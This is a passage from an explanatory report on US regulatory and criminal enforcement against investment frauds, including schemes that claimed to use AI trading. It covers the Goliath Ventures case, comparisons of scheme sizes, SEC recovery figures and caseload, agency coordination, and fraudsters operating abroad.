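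In several other cases the fraud had ended long before the lawsuit. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Sudheesh Nambiar dates his main scheme from November 2018 to May 2024, so the agency sued almost two years after the scheme ended. The gap was about as long for Fuller. A regulator that sues this late can still punish the seller and try to recover any remaining money, but it can't protect anyone from that scheme.

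These delays don't measure how slowly the agencies work, because investors are usually satisfied in the early years of a Ponzi scheme and don't complain. The public also rarely learns when an investigation began, though it did in Spaventa's case.

### The warnings about Goliath Ventures

The case of Goliath, a crypto investment firm in Orlando, Florida, shows that others can notice a fraud before the authorities announce anything. The SEC (2026) alleges that the firm raised at least $425 million from more than 1,300 people. Its founder, Christopher Delgado, promised them returns of 3% to 10% a month from liquidity pools, shared pots of crypto that earn fees when people trade against them. The agency also alleges that Goliath put no money into any pool and that Delgado spent at least $51 million on himself.

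JPMorgan Chase closed Goliath's accounts in June 2025. The firm had already opened accounts at Bank of America, and in August it opened more at Luminate, a smaller bank, where one account received about $42 million from investors by November. A bank protects itself by closing a suspicious account, but the customer can continue at another bank if that bank doesn't know why the account was closed.

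In September 2025 Danny de Hek, a journalist in New Zealand, began publishing claims that Goliath was a Ponzi scheme. He emailed 38 people at a local business association that listed the firm as an investor. The association later said it had questioned Goliath and that the answers misled it. Goliath sued de Hek for defamation and dropped the case after federal agents arrested Delgado in February 2026.

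Delgado pleaded guilty in June to conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering. He admitted taking at least $250 million from at least 1,000 investors. The SEC alleges a total of $425 million, which his plea does not confirm.

### Whether AI schemes are larger or last longer

Goliath and Backward Hat both promised returns of several per cent a month from crypto, started within six months of each other and raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Backward Hat raised more, but it had over a year longer to do so.

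The wider comparison can't support a claim about AI either, because adding or removing one case changes the result so much. The six schemes in the table that sold automated trading or signals raised a median of about $105 million, or $12.5 million without PGI Global. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two other recent SEC cases without an apparent AI claim, a $16 million sale of rights to a crypto token and a college student's $7.8 million funds. The median for those two cases together with Goliath and Nambiar is about $30 million.

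The automated schemes also did not clearly last longer than the others. Cryptoaiml operated for about seven months and Mirror Trading for less than three years, while Goliath lasted about three years and Nambiar's scheme five and a half. Other kinds of fraud can also grow larger without AI. The FTC alleges that IM Mastery Academy, which sold investment training and business opportunities, took in more than $1 billion.

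The way cases reach court distorts any such comparison. Agencies are more likely to pursue a large scheme than a small one, and they may not have noticed a scheme that is still paying its investors. The cases here are also ones that seemed worth describing, often because the seller mentioned AI. To find out whether AI claims help a fraud grow, a researcher would need a list of all the SEC's offering-fraud cases over several years, and someone to classify each sales pitch without knowing how much money the seller had raised.

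### Money ordered and money returned

When a court orders a defendant to pay, regulators can collect no more than the defendant has. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC obtained orders for about $17.9 billion. Of that, $14.9 billion came from one case, over Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in 2009. Excluding that case and amounts that courts treated as already paid, the total was about $2.7 billion.

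The SEC returned about $262 million to harmed investors that year, 24% less than the year before. That equals about 10% of the $2.7 billion, but it isn't a true recovery rate, because money returned in one year often comes from orders in earlier years. Part of the $2.7 billion is also penalties, which do not necessarily go to victims. Still, investors are unlikely to get back most of what a court orders.

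Delgado's plea agreement requires at least $250 million in restitution. The four houses that prosecutors first identified had cost about $14.5 million, so selling them at that price would cover less than 6% of the restitution. By July 2026 the authorities had moved to seize several homes, luxury vehicles and other assets, according to WFTV's *Federal judge accepts plea in Goliath Ventures multi-million dollar fraud case* (2026). Goliath's bankruptcy filing listed assets of no more than $10 million against debts of at least $100 million. Delgado has also settled part of the SEC's case by accepting a ban on selling securities, and the court will decide later how much he must pay.

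Agencies recover much more when they reach the money before the fraudster moves it. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. But these cases are few and unusual. The team has mostly handled business email fraud, in which a company sends a large bank transfer to the wrong account and may notice within days. Of 642 cases involving people aged 60 or over, only 64 concerned investments. A romance-baiting victim may take months to realise anything is wrong, and a bank can't recall a crypto payment.

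Through Operation Level Up, the FBI also looks for people who are currently losing money to crypto investment fraud and tries to reach them before they send more. In 2025 it notified 3,780 people, 78% of whom had not realised they were being deceived. One was about to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account. The FBI referred 38 of them to a specialist because of the risk of suicide.

The FBI estimates that these warnings saved $226 million, or about $60,000 a person. The estimate depends on a guess about how much each victim would otherwise have sent. Even half that saving would compare well with the $262 million that the SEC returned to investors. But the number of people the programme reached was only about 5% of the number who complained about investment fraud that year.

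### The SEC's smaller caseload

The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year, the fewest in about 20 years. Of these, 303 were new, standalone cases, down about 30% from the year before. The rest were follow-on proceedings and cases against companies that had failed to file reports. In the first half of 2026 the agency announced 122 standalone and follow-on actions, down from 146 in the first half of 2025, though the pace picked up in the second quarter.

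Margaret Ryan resigned as director of the SEC's enforcement division in March 2026 after about six months. Her deputy filled in until David Woodcock became director in May. Woodcock had been a partner at Gibson Dunn, which defends companies against the SEC, so the firm's favourable view of the new approach deserves some caution.

The acting director told a conference in March 2026 that the division would pursue "quality over quantity". All three leaders put fraud and the misuse of clients' money ahead of technical violations. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argues that staff who are rewarded for the number of cases they bring will bring weak ones and stretch the law. Investigators also have limited time, and a case about a bank's record-keeping takes hours that they could spend investigating a Ponzi scheme.

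The types of case that disappeared partly support this argument. In 2025 the SEC largely stopped suing over companies' cybersecurity disclosures, unregistered crypto offerings without fraud, and business messages that employees sent on private apps. Those cases would have helped few victims of fake trading bots. Gibson Dunn reports that offering-fraud cases, the category that matters most here, roughly doubled under Atkins. In July 2026 the SEC also announced a working group on fraud against ordinary investors.

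But "quality" is harder to measure than quantity, and the signs are mixed. The amount returned to investors fell. The SEC disclosed for the first time that it had closed 1,095 matters without action, which could mean it cleared innocent people promptly or abandoned good cases. It has also dropped some fraud cases it had already filed, including one from 2024 against the founder of a crypto social media platform.

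Separating fraud from lesser violations can also mislead, because a false form may be the first sign of a theft that nobody can yet prove. The SEC still brings cases over false forms, including its August 2026 lawsuits against 38 supposed advisers. If it generally treated filing violations as minor, it would lose one of its few ways to act before investors lose money.

### Thirteen agencies

At least 13 federal agencies work to counter scams, mostly independently of one another. Bagdoyan reports that none of them knew of a national strategy. The FTC brought 40 cases involving fraud and other consumer-protection violations in fiscal year 2025, including several that challenged exaggerated claims about AI and the income it could produce. The FTC and the SEC can both pursue someone who sells an AI money-making scheme, but neither can send that person to prison.

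The auditors recommended in April 2025 that the FBI lead a common strategy. The FBI agreed, and by that autumn it was planning a joint working group, legal reforms and better tools for tracing crypto. It also said it would need more money and staff. Treasury officials warned that the agencies' overlapping duties could make it hard to carry out a fully coordinated strategy.

Australia has gone further with its National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings together government, police, companies and consumer groups to share information and disrupt scams. The Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses between 2022 and 2023, when losses reported to the FTC rose by more than a tenth. This is encouraging, but one year's figures can change for many reasons, including how many victims report.

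### Operators abroad

American agencies have the most trouble with fraudsters in other countries. The FTC may need bank records or testimony from abroad before it can sue. One way to get these is to hire foreign lawyers and ask a foreign court for help, but the court may refuse. Some countries don't allow anyone to collect evidence before filing a lawsuit. Many will not enforce another country's civil penalties, so the SEC may be unable to collect its $1.2 million judgment against AI Investment Education Foundation in China or Malaysia, even if the owners are found there.

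The FTC also acknowledges that the threat of a civil lawsuit does little to deter people willing to commit crimes, so it prioritizes suing businesses within its reach that help foreign fraudsters. In 2025 Paddle, a British payment company with an American subsidiary, agreed to pay $5 million over claims that it processed payments for a computer-repair scam run from Cyprus. The same approach could work against companies that carry payments or phone calls for investment fraud, and the lawsuits over Meta's advertising rest on a similar idea. The approach works less well when victims send crypto directly to the fraudster.

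Criminal investigators can go further than regulators. The Scam Center Strike Force, based at the US Attorney's Office in Washington, combines prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service. It is trying to find the leaders of the worst compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, including people linked to Chinese organised crime. It also aims to shut off the American internet services and social media accounts that the compounds use. The FBI's annual report describes these aims but gives no number of arrests or convictions, so it is not enough to judge the Strike Force's results.

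The FBI's work in India better shows what cooperation can achieve. The FBI and Indian police carried out 13 joint operations against call centres in 2025, which led to about 175 arrests. The call centres mainly ran technical-support and government-impersonation scams. Local police were willing to raid them, but investigators can't count on that everywhere. In Georgia, for example, prosecutors allege that the head of the security service took bribes to protect call centres.

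Authorities can also act against websites without catching anyone, as Hong Kong did with the Quantum AI sites. In May 2025 the FBI published lists of web addresses linked to Funnull Technology, whose systems had helped manage sites for crypto investment scams. Internet providers and banks can use such lists to block or check traffic. But a fraudster can register a new address in minutes, so the number of blocked sites is a better measure of the authorities' activity than of the money they saved.

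### What the records leave out

Nobody knows how many schemes the agencies have missed. The schemes in the table came to light after they ran out of money, stopped paying or had enough victims willing to complain. An organiser who promises 1% a month, steals slowly and keeps most investors from withdrawing could last much longer than Backward Hat. MT Properties, the timber fraud, lasted at least 15 years. Average durations calculated from known cases could therefore be much too short.

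The records also show more about Americans who used their own names than about organised groups overseas. Most of the defendants are individuals in Indiana, Texas and Florida, but the FBI's loss figures suggest that investment fraud comes mainly from Southeast Asia.

The records are least useful for identifying the AI tools fraudsters used, as the Cryptoaiml and Morocoin cases showed. Instead of applying a single label, the FBI could improve its figures by asking victims whether the seller claimed to use AI and, separately, whether they think AI produced any of the messages, voices or videos. Victims would still fail to recognize most text written with a language model.
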